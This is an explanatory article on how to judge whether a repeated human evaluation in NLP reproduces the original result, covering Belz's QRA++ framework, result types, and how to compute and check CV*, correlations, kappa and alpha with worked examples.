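# Judging whether a repeated human evaluation reproduces the original result: coefficient of variation, correlation, Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

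## What is compared when a human evaluation is repeated

In a human evaluation, people rate, rank or label text produced by computer programs to measure its quality. Such evaluations are common in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to translate, summarise and generate language. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that the field widely regards human evaluation as its litmus test of quality. They say a basic requirement is that an evaluation should support the same conclusions when repeated, but that NLP researchers virtually never ask whether this holds.

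When another team repeats a human evaluation, it usually uses the same texts and new evaluators. The first evaluation is called the original study and the later one the repeat study. Their results hardly ever match exactly, so the team has to judge how close the two sets of numbers are. How to do this depends first on what kind of numbers they are.

### From judgments to scores

The *systems* are the programs being compared, and the *evaluators* are the people who judge their output. The *quality criterion* is the single property they judge, such as fluency or factual truth. An *item* is what an evaluator judges at one time, either one output or several side by side.

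Yao and colleagues (2022), for example, built a program that writes questions and answers about children's stories. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the study's readability evaluation. Five evaluators worked through a spreadsheet in which each row held a section of a story, a question and an answer. They rated readability, defined in the instructions as correct grammar and clear language, with a whole number from 1 (worst) to 5. There were 361 items, about 120 for each of three systems: the new program, an older baseline program, and the dataset's own reference questions, which the study scored as a system, as studies often do. The average ratings were 4.71 for the new program, 4.08 for the baseline and 4.95 for the reference questions.

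Rating each output alone, as here, is called direct quality estimation. In relative quality estimation, the evaluator compares outputs. For paraphrasing, Hosking and Lapata (2021) showed people two outputs and asked which was closer in meaning to the input. Bai and colleagues (2021) had people pick the best and the worst of four summaries. A system's score was the share of times people chose it as best minus the share as worst, so a score could be negative.

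Turning judgments into a score also involves choices. August and colleagues (2022) asked two evaluators whether computer-written definitions of scientific terms contained any errors, yes or no, and reported the percentage of definitions with errors for each system. If a definition counts as wrong only when both evaluators answer yes, the best of the three systems has errors in 16 per cent of its definitions. If one yes is enough, the same judgments give 38 per cent. A repeat study therefore has to copy the counting rule as well as the question.

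In 2025 Braun, at the University of Twente, repeated the readability evaluation, again with five evaluators. The new program scored 3.85, the baseline 3.14 and the reference questions 4.38. All three scores were more than half a point lower than in the original evaluation, on a scale that spans four points, but their order was the same. Whether the result reproduced therefore depends on whether one compares the scores or the ranking. One could also compare the individual judgments, but that needs the raw data from both studies, which is not always available.

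### Repeatability and reproducibility

*A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP* (Belz, 2022) collects half a dozen definitions of reproducibility and related terms and finds that no two fully agree. The Association for Computing Machinery calls it reproduction when a different team gets the results with materials partly from the original authors, and replication when the team works without those materials. Drummond (2009) uses replication for re-running an experiment exactly and reproduction for reaching the same result by different means.

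Belz addresses this by borrowing definitions from metrology, the science of measurement, whose standard reference is the International Vocabulary of Metrology. It defines repeatability as "measurement precision under a set of repeatability conditions of measurement". Those conditions are the same procedure, operators (the people who do the measuring), measuring system, operating conditions and place, with repeats on the same or similar objects over a short time. Reproducibility is also measurement precision, but under conditions that include different places, operators or measuring systems. According to the entry, a specification should list, as far as is practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

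On Belz's reading both terms therefore name one quantity, precision, meaning the closeness of repeated measurements to one another. Only the conditions differ. And both are properties of measurements, so that strictly speaking neither a system nor a score nor a conclusion is reproducible. In symbols:

R(M₁, …, Mₙ) = Precision(v₁, …, vₙ), where Mᵢ: (m, O, tᵢ, Cᵢ) ↦ vᵢ

Each measurement Mᵢ takes the quantity being measured (m), an object (O), a time (tᵢ) and a set of conditions (Cᵢ), and returns a value vᵢ. In *QRA++*, Belz (2025) applies this to language research, where the object is a system, the quantity is an evaluation measure, and the conditions are the properties of the experiment. For the question-writing program, m is mean readability on the 1-to-5 scale, v₁ is 4.71 and v₂ is 3.85. R is repeatability if all the Cᵢ are identical, and reproducibility if at least one condition differs.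 Precision concerns only the spread of the values, not whether any of them is right.

Spread is a matter of degree, so an assessment based on it gives a number, whereas older practice gave a yes or a no. A number is also more practical. In a survey of 513 pairs of original and repeat scores, Belz notes, only 14 per cent of the pairs were identical, even though nearly all the scores came from automatic metrics, which involve no human judgement. Exact agreement is therefore an unrealistic standard for human ratings, and a verdict of "not reproduced" would cover both a score that moved by a hundredth and a score that halved. A team could set a tolerance and count any result within it as a success, but Belz complains that in practice each team applies its own criterion, often without stating it, so the verdicts cannot be compared.

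The definition also treats the original study's result, v₁, as just one of n values, which matters when there is more than one repeat. In *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz and Thomson (2024) report cases in which two repeats of the same study led to very different conclusions about how reproducible it was. Rather than choose between the repeats, Belz computes precision over all three sets of results.

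Cohen and colleagues (2018) do not limit reproducibility to scores. They treat it as a property of outcomes, meaning whether someone arrives at the same conclusions, findings or values. This is the more natural question for a reader who only wants to know whether the new question-writing program beats the baseline, and Braun's repeat shows that it clearly does, despite the lower scores. In the 2022 article, Belz separates three questions about a repeat: how easily the system can be recreated, how similar the scores are, and whether the same claims hold. Belz says that metrology addresses only the second, while comparisons of rankings and correlations add further insight. The statistics for rankings and findings are therefore additions to the metrological core. The vocabulary's definitions do not specify them, or how to compute precision.

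They do imply an order of work. To learn what a change of evaluators does to the scores, one first has to know how much the scores vary when nothing changes. Belz's full procedure therefore has two phases:

1. Fix every condition, measure at least twice and compute the precision. If the values spread more than one would like, look for a condition that slipped, fix that one too, and measure again.
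2. Vary chosen conditions on purpose, measure again under each combination, and compute the precision of each new set.

The difference between the two precision figures estimates the effect of the change. Suppose the spread in scores is 5 per cent when the same evaluators repeat the evaluation and 12 per cent when new evaluators do it. Changing the evaluators then accounts for about 7 percentage points of the spread, and the other 5 would occur even with the same evaluators.

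Repeats of published human evaluations almost always skip the first phase, which would provide a baseline, because the original study is over and its evaluators are no longer available. In the one remaining phase, researchers gather the existing values, list whatever conditions they can find out, and compute one precision figure with no baseline to compare it against. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *The ReproGen Shared Task on Reproducibility of Human Evaluations in NLG*, could point to one earlier paper that came close to providing a baseline. In that paper, Belz and Kow (2011) re-ran two evaluations of text-generating systems with the same groups of evaluators. The correlation between the two rounds, where 1 means that the scores rise and fall in perfect step, was 0.87 for one quality criterion and above 0.94 for the other three. These correlations are high, but they do not show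 how far the scores shifted between rounds.

### The conditions and the datasheet

Belz states each condition as a name with a value, such as "number of evaluators: 5". For human evaluations, the names come from the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a questionnaire that Shimorina and Belz published in 2021 and that reached version 3.0 in 2024. Researchers fill in one sheet for the original evaluation and one for the repeat, then compare the two to see what changed.

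For assessing reproducibility, Belz keeps 18 questions from the full sheet and adds four properties that matter mainly for automatic scoring. Several of the 18 are about the evaluators: how many there are, what kind of people they are, whether they know the subject, whether they had training or practice, and whether the authors are among them. Others are about the question they are given, including its exact wording, the type of rating scale or other instrument, and whether evaluators judge each output separately or compare outputs. The rest cover things like the number of items, the kinds of text the systems take in and produce, the tool that collects the responses, and the checks on response quality.

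These properties should form a minimal set. If all of them match, one expects the results to match, and if the results then differ, there may be a reproducibility problem. Different results are unsurprising when some properties differ. Belz concedes that there is no objective basis yet for stopping at these 22, and suggests using the list to control how strict the assessment is. A longer list makes fewer pairs of studies count as "the same experiment".

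In each of four pairs of studies from 2021, the repeat team used the same texts, quality criteria and method of measurement as the original team.

| What people judged | Evaluators in the original | Evaluators in the repeat | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch football reports | 20 people found on a university campus | 20 present and former computing staff and postgraduates, older on average | Paper forms in one sitting became an untimed online survey; the repeat added a quality check |
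| English company descriptions | 19 colleagues from the research lab | 19 friends and acquaintances | A web page with a slider became a Google form with checkboxes |
| Croatian machine translations | 7 students and researchers in computational linguistics, with mixed experience of machine translation | 7 translation students with roughly equal experience | Few; the repeat followed the original closely |
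| English texts with and without hedging phrases | 25 master's students, 14 of them native speakers | 11 work colleagues, 5 of them native speakers | A paper form became an online form |

Belz and colleagues judged the original and repeat evaluators to be most unlike each other for the company descriptions and the hedged texts, and these two pairs of evaluations also had the lowest correlations between original and repeat scores. The choice of evaluators could plausibly matter that much, but there are only four pairs. The company descriptions also trail the translations only slightly on one of the two correlation measures (0.68 against 0.69), and their scores moved less than the translations' did.

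All this assumes that the original authors wrote down their conditions. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a large survey of how papers report human evaluations of generated text, points out that authors complete reproducibility checklists without outside validation and peer reviewers rarely audit them, so important parts of a study's design go unreported. A team repeating the study then has to ask the original authors or guess, which is one reason two studies never match on every condition.

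### Where the measures come from

Most of the evidence, and the measures themselves, grew out of a series of shared tasks, in which several teams work on a problem set by the organisers. REPROLANG, in 2020, offered 11 papers for reproduction, only one of which included human scores. ReproGen 2021 was the first shared task on human evaluations; nine teams registered and four submitted work. It ran again in 2022 and continued as ReproNLP from 2023 to 2025. ReproHum, a British-funded project, ran alongside these tasks. Its aims included the first multi-laboratory test of human evaluations in NLP, according to *ReproHum*, a description by CiTIUS, one of the partner institutes. The project planned two repeats, at separate laboratories, for each experiment in its current batch, and its partners wrote all eight of the 2025 submissions, although the grant had ended in May 2024. Belz set out Quantified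 Reproducibility Assessment (QRA) in 2021, with a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples as its central statistic, and the first ReproGen already used it. *Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results* (2022), by Belz, Popović and Mille, then tried the method on 18 combinations of system and evaluation measure, each with one to seven repeats. The 2025 extension, QRA++, added measures for sets of scores, for labels and for findings about which system is better.

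The organisers described the 2025 edition of ReproNLP as "likely the last", but a call for papers that December, *The Fifth Generation, Evaluation & Metrics Workshop (GEM)* (Schmidtova, 2025), announced a 2026 edition. It was planned as part of the workshop in San Diego in July 2026, with teams again repeating human evaluations and assessing them by the QRA++ methods. The measures are also used outside language research. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that tell people what they could change to get a different decision from an automated system, uses QRA++ instead of pass-or-fail thresholds to judge its own reproductions of published results.

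## Sorting the results and choosing a measure

Under QRA++, a team first lists the results of the original study and sorts them by type. Belz distinguishes four types:

- Type I: a single score, such as a system's mean rating or its number of errors.
- Type II: a set of related scores, such as the mean ratings of all the systems for one quality criterion.
- Type III: categorical labels that evaluators attach to pieces of text of any length, from a word to a whole output. "Wrong name" and "contains an error" are examples.
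- Type IV: findings about differences between systems, either in the authors' own words or implied by their numbers.

The same figures can appear under several types. The mean ratings of three systems are three Type I results. Together they form one Type II result, and the ranking of the systems by those ratings gives Type IV results. The numbering has also changed over time. In *Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation* (2022), Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues use the fourth type for the evaluators' free-text notes, which they found too varied to compare.

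### Measures and levels

| Type of result | Original and one repeat | Original and two or more repeats | What one value can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: single score | CV* | CV* | One system. For a criterion or a study, the mean of the systems' values |
| II: set of scores | Pearson's r, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ | Mean of r or ρ over all pairs of studies; Kendall's W | One criterion |
| III: labels | Kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | One system or one criterion. For a study, the mean of the criteria's values |
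| IV: findings | P | P | One criterion or a whole study |

CV*, the small-sample coefficient of variation, gives the spread of the scores as a percentage of their mean, so a higher value means a less reproducible score. The correlation r compares the scores, while the correlations ρ and τ compare only their rankings. W measures how well three or more rankings agree. Kappa and alpha measure how much labels agree beyond chance. P is the share of system pairs that two studies place in the same order.

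The gaps in the last column follow from the data each measure needs. A correlation needs scores for several systems, so it cannot be computed for a single system. It cannot be computed for a whole study either, because a study may score fluency from 1 to 5 and accuracy in per cent, and those scores should not be pooled. CV*, kappa and alpha can be reported for a whole study only as averages, and Belz warns that an average can hide large differences between criteria.

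Averaging results over a whole study can hide differences between its criteria. Gabriel and colleagues (2022) evaluated text about readers' reactions to news headlines, and Mahlaza and colleagues (2024) repeated the evaluation, both with three systems and two criteria. Belz calculates a mean CV* of 44.83 for overall quality and 10.46 for socio-political acceptability. The mean for the whole study is 27.65, which is far from both. The repeat reversed the order of all three system pairs on overall quality but kept the order of two of the three on acceptability, so P for the whole study is two pairs out of six. Belz therefore treats each criterion as a separate experiment, even when the same researchers tested several at once.

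### A small evaluation, sorted

Suppose a paper compares three programs, A, B and C, that summarise the minutes of the same 40 council meetings. Five evaluators rate the fluency of all 120 summaries from 1 to 5. To measure factual accuracy, the researchers highlight 50 claims in each program's summaries, and two evaluators together give each claim one label: correct, wrong number, wrong name or unsupported. The paper reports these results and concludes that A writes the most fluent summaries and makes the fewest errors.

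| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean fluency | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Claims with an error | 12% | 20% | 18% |

Another team then repeats the evaluation with new evaluators, the same summaries and the same highlighted claims. It can make four kinds of comparison.

| Result | Type | Measure | What the team needs from both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six scores | I | CV*, six values | The published score and the lowest point of its scale |
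| The three fluency means; the three error percentages | II | Correlation, one per criterion | The scores of all three systems |
| The 150 labels on claims | III | Kappa, for each system or for all claims together | Every label, matched claim by claim |
| The order of the systems | IV | P, over three pairs per criterion and six in the study | The scores, or just the rankings |

The paper's conclusion contains four pairwise findings, with A ahead of both B and C on each criterion. P also counts the two comparisons between B and C, one per criterion, because their scores imply an order. On errors, B has 10 in 50 and C has 9, a difference of one claim. If the repeat reverses that order, P falls from six out of six to five out of six, the same drop as if it reversed the much wider gap in fluency between B and C.

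Some findings cannot be counted in P. Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, repeated Vamvas and Sennrich's (2022) evaluation of a program that highlights phrases a machine translation has wrongly added or left out. One original finding was that differences in syntax cause some of the false alarms about added content. Plátek and colleagues confirmed it, though their evaluators gave that reason about 40 per cent less often. This finding does not rank one system against another, so the team had to compare the results in prose. The organisers of the 2025 shared task used only pairwise orders so that their results would be comparable across studies.

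### Results that fit more than one type

In the invented evaluation, the 12 per cent of claims with an error is a Type I result, because under Belz's rule labels become Type I once someone has aggregated them into a score for a system. The 50 labels behind the score remain Type III. Comparing the scores can give a very different result from comparing the labels.

Huidrom and colleagues repeated an evaluation of a program that checks whether a generated text matches the data it describes. In 100 cases where the program disagreed with a reference label, evaluators decided whether the program was right, the reference was right, or neither. They sided with the program 42 times in the original study and 40 times when the same two people repeated the task, and the counts of the three answers in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.965. The counts alone would make this part of the evaluation look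 highly repeatable, but the answers matched on only half of the cases, and kappa was 0.14, where 0 is the level of chance. (The original evaluators had split the cases without recording who took which, so the team drew half of the new answers at random from each person.) Comparing the counts is enough if the original paper used the labels only to report how often the program was right, but an analysis of which cases the program got wrong also depends on the individual labels.

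The correlation in this example is calculated across the three possible answers rather than across competing systems. This is a valid Type II comparison because the counts are related scores, but it measures something different from a correlation across systems. In the invented evaluation, a team could correlate the numbers of wrong names across the three programs, or the numbers of each kind of error within one program, and should state which it did.

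A team can also analyze ratings on a 1-to-5 scale in two ways. Belz lists the mean quality rating as a Type I result, and for most published studies only the mean is available to compare. If the team has the individual ratings, it can treat them as ordered labels and check whether the same outputs received the same ratings. Fleiss's kappa suits this poorly because it counts 4 versus 5 as the same amount of disagreement as 1 versus 5. James's guide to agreement measures, *Counting on Consensus* (2026), recommends two that give partial credit for near misses: weighted kappa, which works for exactly two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha with a distance suited to ordered scales, which works for any number. If five evaluators rated each output in each study, the team first has to reduce each output's five ratings to one per study, for instance by taking the median. The team would still need a separate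 CV* for the fluency means, since the means can be close even when the labels agree poorly.

CV* requires a scale with a known lowest point, which Belz shifts to 0 because the result would otherwise depend on where the scale begins. A rating from 1 to 5 becomes a rating from 0 to 4, and an average rank of 1.38, where 1 is the best possible, becomes 0.38. Best-worst scores need the shift most, since they run from −1 to 1 and can average close to zero. In the evaluation of summaries by Bai and colleagues that ReproNLP 2025 included, one system scored 0.06 in the original and 0.08 in the repeat. After adding 1 to both scores, CV* is about 2. Without the shift it would be about 28, and for scores of 0.06 and −0.06 it would be undefined, because the mean would be zero.

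Counts already start at 0, but they mean little without the number of items that evaluators examined. Plátek and colleagues' evaluators marked 135 of 611 highlighted omissions as real translation errors, compared with 240 of 609 in the original. These totals are almost equal, so the team could compare the raw counts. If a repeat used only half of the texts, evaluators would find fewer errors even with perfect agreement, so the team should compare rates. The range of permitted answers also matters when evaluators count errors or facts directly. In one ReproNLP experiment, they could enter from 0 to 20 facts, while the record for another, on redundancies, lists only "count".

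Evaluators who choose which spans to label also create a difficulty, because kappa and alpha in their ordinary forms compare labels on the same items, and two people marking errors may underline different words. James suggests using F1 in this case, treating one person's spans as predictions and the other's as the correct answer, then scoring how many match exactly. Gamma aligns the two sets of spans and then corrects for chance, accounting for differences in both position and label. Belz's table includes neither measure. Plátek and colleagues could use alpha because the program had already highlighted the spans, so both studies labelled the same ones.

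### What data each measure needs

CV* requires the least data. One published score from each study and the limits of the scale are enough, and sometimes a score can be estimated from a chart. Reif and colleagues (2022) showed their scores for rewritten sentences only in a bar chart, so Onderková and colleagues (2025) estimated them by counting pixels, to within about 0.3 per cent. Belz and colleagues judged the effect of this error negligible because the two studies' scores differed by more than ten points for every system.

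Correlations need the scores of every system in both studies, and they are informative only with at least three systems. With two, the coefficient can only be 1 or −1, unless a study gives both systems the same score. Plátek and colleagues had sets of two percentages each, obtained a correlation of 1 for both, and remarked that there was little point in calculating it. P needs only the order of the systems, so a paper that prints only a ranking still allows a Type IV comparison.

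Kappa and alpha need the most data. A team can't calculate them from published percentages, because many different sets of labels produce the same percentages. The team needs each study's label for each item and a way to match the items across studies. It also needs one set of labels per study, because Belz treats all the labels from one experiment as the work of a single rater. When Plátek and colleagues repeated an evaluation, about half of the items had labels from two evaluators, so they kept one of the two at random.

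Raw labels also let a team check the original calculations. Plátek and colleagues found that the original study's script kept only the last annotation when a sentence contained several highlighted spans. Correcting the script restored 54 examples to the original results and 56 to the repeat, less than 4 per cent of the data in each case.

Such labels are often unavailable. Belz and colleagues reported no Type III comparisons in the 2025 shared task, because most of the experiments had no such results and the organisers lacked part of the original raw annotations for some of those that did. Even the information needed to run a repeat is hard to get. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, searched for earlier human evaluations to repeat and found that only 13 per cent of papers qualified. A team planning a repeat should therefore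 ask for the item-level labels at the start and publish its own.

### Kappa or alpha

Published rules for choosing between Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha conflict. Huidrom and colleagues choose by the number of labels on each item. They used Fleiss's kappa for judging whether the program or the reference was right, where each case had exactly one answer. For the sources of error they used Krippendorff's alpha, because evaluators could select several sources for a case, or none.

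Belz's QRA++ paper gives two rules for choosing between kappa and alpha. Its list of measures gives Fleiss's kappa for several raters and Krippendorff's alpha for several raters with multiple labels, as do the instructions for the 2025 shared task. Its table of measures instead gives kappa for two studies and alpha for more than two. The notes to the table identify the kappa as Fleiss's, but the section on labels names Cohen's. Plátek and colleagues computed alpha for two studies with one label per span, which fits neither rule.

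Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies, while Fleiss's pools the frequencies of all raters. According to *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), Cohen's also assumes that the same two people rated every item, whereas Fleiss's allows different people for different items. Fleiss's is therefore better for comparing studies, because each study counts as one "rater" but usually involves several people who divided the work. James lists it for three or more annotators, but the formula also works for two.

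The number of studies is a poor reason to switch coefficients, since both can handle two studies or more. Huidrom and colleagues themselves computed one Fleiss's kappa across three sets of answers. The form of the labels is a better guide:

- If each item has exactly one label from each study and the labels have no order, use Fleiss's kappa.
- If items can have several labels, if some labels are missing, or if the labels are ordered, use Krippendorff's alpha and state how it measures the distance between labels. For several labels per item, that means a distance between sets of labels.
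- If evaluators marked their own spans, use F1 or gamma.

With three or more studies and one label per item, a team can report Krippendorff's alpha alongside Fleiss's kappa to match Belz's table. The two seldom differ by much on complete data of this kind. A team that reports kappa should write "Fleiss's kappa" or "Cohen's kappa" in full so that a later team knows which to compute.

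## Single scores: computing the small-sample coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a set of scores divided by their mean. CV* is the same quantity with two corrections for small samples. Belz adds them because reproduction studies mostly supply only two to four scores, and with so few the plain coefficient tends to come out too low, which makes results look more reproducible than they are. The formula is:

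CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|, where s* = s / c4(n)

Here n is the number of studies, including the original, m is the mean of their scores, s is their sample standard deviation, and c4(n) is a constant that depends only on n.

### The six steps

The question-writing program of Yao and colleagues scored 4.71 for readability in the original evaluation and 3.85 in Braun's repeat, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its CV* takes six steps:

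1. Subtract the lowest point of the scale from each score. This gives 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Take the mean, m = 3.28.
3. Take the sample standard deviation. Each score lies 0.43 from the mean. Square both distances, add them (0.3698), divide by n − 1, which is 1 here, and take the square root: s = 0.608.
4. Divide s by c4(2), which is 0.798: s* = 0.762.
5. Divide s* by m: 0.2324.
6. Multiply by 1 + 1/8, or 1.125, and by 100: CV* = 26.14.

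Belz and colleagues report the same figure. The other two systems in the evaluation have values of 35.91 (the baseline) and 15.51 (the reference questions), and the mean of the three is 25.85. The organisers round values only when printing them, which is worth copying because rounding s or m early can change the last digits of the result.

Without the first step, CV* for the program would be 20.0. The judgments and the gap between the two scores would be the same, but the mean would be 4.28 instead of 3.28. If the researchers had numbered the same five answers from 0 to 4, CV* would have been 26.14 without any shift. Leaving out the shift can distort the result much more. Gu and colleagues (2022) had evaluators rank the outputs of two summarising programs as 1 or 2, and one program's average rank was 1.38 in the original and 1.27 and 1.49 in two repeats. CV* is 35.39 after subtracting 1 from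 each rank and 9.7 without the subtraction.

The shift makes scales comparable, but it does not give them a natural zero. NIST's *Coefficient of Variation*, a page of software documentation from the US standards agency, advises using the coefficient only for data with a meaningful zero. It gives the example of temperature, where the same measurements have different coefficients in kelvins and degrees Celsius. Similarly, a readability rating of 1 is the worst answer the form allowed, but it does not mean the text had no readability at all. If the researchers had added a lower option that nobody chose, the scores would be further from the bottom of the scale and CV* would fall. The zero point is therefore a convention, which causes no problem as long as everyone follows it.

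The third step divides by n − 1 because the mean is computed from the same scores and so lies closer to them than the true mean does. Dividing by n would make the variance too small. Some software does this by default, which for two studies lowers the standard deviation by a factor of 1.41. The program's CV* would then be 18.5. The constant c4(n) assumes division by n − 1, as *C4 Function*, a manual page for the statistics package SAS, specifies.

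The fourth step is necessary because an unbiased variance does not have an unbiased square root. Suppose two samples give variances of 1 and 9. Their average is 5, whose square root is 2.24, but the two standard deviations are 1 and 3, which average only 2. Taking the root first always lowers the average in this way, so s is too small on average even though its square is right. For scores that follow a normal distribution, the exact size of the shortfall is known:

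c4(n) = √(2/(n − 1)) × Γ(n/2) / Γ((n − 1)/2)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In practice one can look the constants up.

| Studies (n) | c4(n) | 1 + 1/(4n) | CV* divided by the plain coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.798 | 1.125 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.886 | 1.083 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.921 | 1.063 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 1.050 | 1.12 |
| 8 | 0.965 | 1.031 | 1.07 |

With two studies, the corrections raise the plain coefficient by 41 per cent. Anyone comparing a CV* with a coefficient of variation from another field should first check which corrections that field uses.

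Dividing by the mean removes the unit of measurement, so the coefficient can be compared across different kinds of measurement. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) compares seven weighings of an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, which range from 87.2 to 92 grams, with eight accuracy scores for a program that grades essays by language learners, which range from 0.680 to 0.732. Their corrected standard deviations, 2.2 grams and 0.026, can't be compared directly because they are on different scales. Their CV* values are 2.6 and 3.8, so the weighings agree more closely. Belz considered another unit-free measure, the percentage of values within a given number of standard deviations, but preferred the coefficient because it is better known and easier to understand.

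### Three studies

With three or more studies, only the constants in the calculation change. Hosking and Lapata's evaluation of paraphrasing programs was repeated twice, once by Steen and Markert and once by Arvan and Parde, with 120 evaluators each time. Scores range from −100, for a system that lost every comparison, to 100, for one that won them all. The VAE system scored 58 in the original and 57 in both repeats.

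The scale starts at −100, so shifting it to start at 0 adds 100 to each score, giving 158, 157 and 157. The mean is 157.33. The deviations from the mean are 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, and their squares sum to 0.667. Dividing by n − 1 = 2 and taking the square root gives s = 0.577. Dividing s by c4(3) gives s* = 0.651, and dividing s* by the mean gives 0.00414. Multiplying by 1.083 and by 100 gives a CV* of 0.45, one of the lowest values in the 2025 shared task.

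The second decimal of such a small value means little because the scores 58 and 57 are rounded to whole numbers. The first could be anything from 57.5 to 58.5 and the second anything from 56.5 to 57.5, so CV* could be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.8.

The shift raised CV* for the 1-to-5 ratings, but it lowers CV* on a scale that starts below 0. Separator, another system in the same evaluation, scored −6, −3 and 1.44, which gives a CV* of 4.69 with the shift and 182 without it.

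### A shortcut for two studies

Most reproductions have only one repeat, and for two scores the formula shrinks to almost nothing. Call the difference between the scores d. Each score lies d/2 from the mean, so the squared distances add up to d²/2, and s = d/√2. Dividing by c4(2), which equals √(2/π), gives s* = d × √π/2, or 0.886 × d. Multiplying by 1.125 gives 0.997 × d. Therefore:

CV* = 99.7 × d / m

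For two studies, CV* is 99.7 times the difference between the shifted scores divided by their mean, so it nearly equals the difference as a percentage of the mean. The readability scores differ by 0.86 and their shifted mean is 3.28, so CV* is 99.7 × 0.86 / 3.28 = 26.14. The order of the scores does not matter. CV* is largest when one study's score is at the bottom of the scale. The difference is then twice the mean, and CV* is 199.4 for any higher score in the other study.

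The number 0.886 can cause confusion because it has two uses in these calculations. A columnist for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics reports finding it as a multiplier in an article on concrete production and as a divisor in another discussion of quality control. Both are correct. For two values, multiplying their difference by 0.886 estimates the standard deviation. For three values, s has to be divided by c4(3), which is also √π/2, or about 0.886.

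### Checking published values

A reader can use the shortcut to check a published CV* in a few seconds. For the scientific definitions of August and colleagues, it gives the same CV* values as the 2025 organisers, which are 111.99 for a program whose error rate went from 16 to 57 per cent and 21.42 for one whose rate went from 67 to 54 per cent. Percentages already start at 0, so they need no shift.

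Small mismatches are normal when two scores are very close. In the evaluation by Bai and colleagues, the reference summaries scored 0.26 in the original and 0.25 in the repeat. The shortcut gives a CV* of 0.79, while the organisers reported 0.56. Rounding can explain the gap, since the unrounded scores could differ by 0 to 0.02, which would put CV* between 0 and 1.6.

Rounding cannot explain two of the values that Plátek and colleagues published for their repeat of Vamvas and Sennrich's evaluation. The evaluation's scores are the percentages of highlighted phrases that evaluators confirmed as errors.

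| Phrases highlighted as | Confirmed as | Original | Repeat | Published CV* | CV* from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added content | Addition errors | 2.3 | 1.95 | 16.42 | 16.4 |
| Added content | Any errors | 7.4 | 6.77 | 8.86 | 8.9 |
| Omitted content | Omission errors | 36.3 | 14.23 | 19.56 | 87.1 |
| Omitted content | Any errors | 39.4 | 22.09 | 15.34 | 56.1 |

The first two rows agree with the formula. In the last two, the published value equals 0.886 times the difference between the scores, to two decimals. That is s*, the result of the fourth step, so the team seems to have printed the standard deviation in percentage points and left out the last two steps. As a result, the published column makes the third score, which fell by more than half, look about as reproducible as the first, which fell from 2.3 to 1.95. Plátek and colleagues wrote that three of the four values lay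 between 15 and 20. They did notice the drop, though, because both repeat scores for omitted content fall outside the 95 per cent confidence intervals they calculated around the original scores.

The shared task's organisers also recalculated the results for this experiment. *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) combines the original with both repeats, one by Plátek and colleagues and one by Klubička and Kelleher. For omitted content with any error, the three scores are 39.41, 35.29 and 22.09, and the reported CV* is 34.28, which matches the formula. The paper gives no value for the original and Plátek's repeat alone, and none at all for omission errors, so it does not directly check the 56 or the 87. But it uses the same scores for the original and Plátek's repeat, 39.41 and 22.09, and the shortcut applied to those gives 56.

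Their three-way value is lower because Klubička and Kelleher's score is close to the original. Belz and Thomson greyed out that value and excluded it from their comparison of experiments because the scores came from different versions of a script that contained a bug. Using the corrected script's score for Plátek's repeat, 22.56, lowers the two-way value only to 54, so the bug does not explain the mismatch either.

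### Two corrections for one bias

The fourth and sixth steps both raise the result, and they appear to correct largely the same bias. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average value of s over many sets of n studies is c4(n) times the true standard deviation. Dividing by c4(n) then removes the bias completely, so it is unclear what the factor 1 + 1/(4n) corrects.

Belz credits the factor 1 + 1/(4n) to Sokal and Rohlf (1971). NIST also gives it, as the correction for normally distributed data, but applies it to the plain coefficient, where s has not been divided by c4(n). Used this way, the factor is a substitute for c4(n). The sizes of the two corrections support this reading. Dividing by c4(n) multiplies the coefficient by 1.253 for two studies, 1.128 for three and 1.036 for eight, while 1 + 1/(4n) is 1.125, 1.083 and 1.031. The approximation is poor for two studies and good for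 eight.

The next table shows each version's average value as a percentage of the true coefficient, along with its result for the readability scores. The averages are calculated from the formulas, assuming normally distributed scores and a spread that is small compared with the mean.

| Version | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 8 | Readability scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80 | 89 | 97 | 18.5 |
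| Factor 1 + 1/(4n) only | 90 | 96 | 99.5 | 20.9 |
| c4(n) only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 23.2 |
| Both, as in CV* | 112.5 | 108 | 103 | 26.1 |

With two studies, using both corrections gives a result 12.5 per cent too high, while using the factor alone gives one 10 per cent too low. With three studies, the errors are 8 and 4 per cent. Belz's 2021 article uses both corrections, although its printed formula shows only the factor. Its eight accuracy scores give the published 3.818 only with both corrections, and 3.68 with the factor alone.

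The second factor could be defended if dividing by the sample mean introduced a downward bias of its own. Breunig (2001), in *An almost unbiased estimator of the coefficient of variation*, studied the square of the coefficient. Because the squared coefficient involves no square root, c4(n) does not apply, and any bias must come from the division. For normal data, Breunig finds an upward bias of roughly 3 × CV²/n, as a share of the squared coefficient. With a true coefficient of 20 per cent and two studies, the squared coefficient comes out about 6 per cent too high. The approximation is meant for large samples, so the exact figure is unreliable for n = 2, but the direction of the bias counts against a second upward correction.

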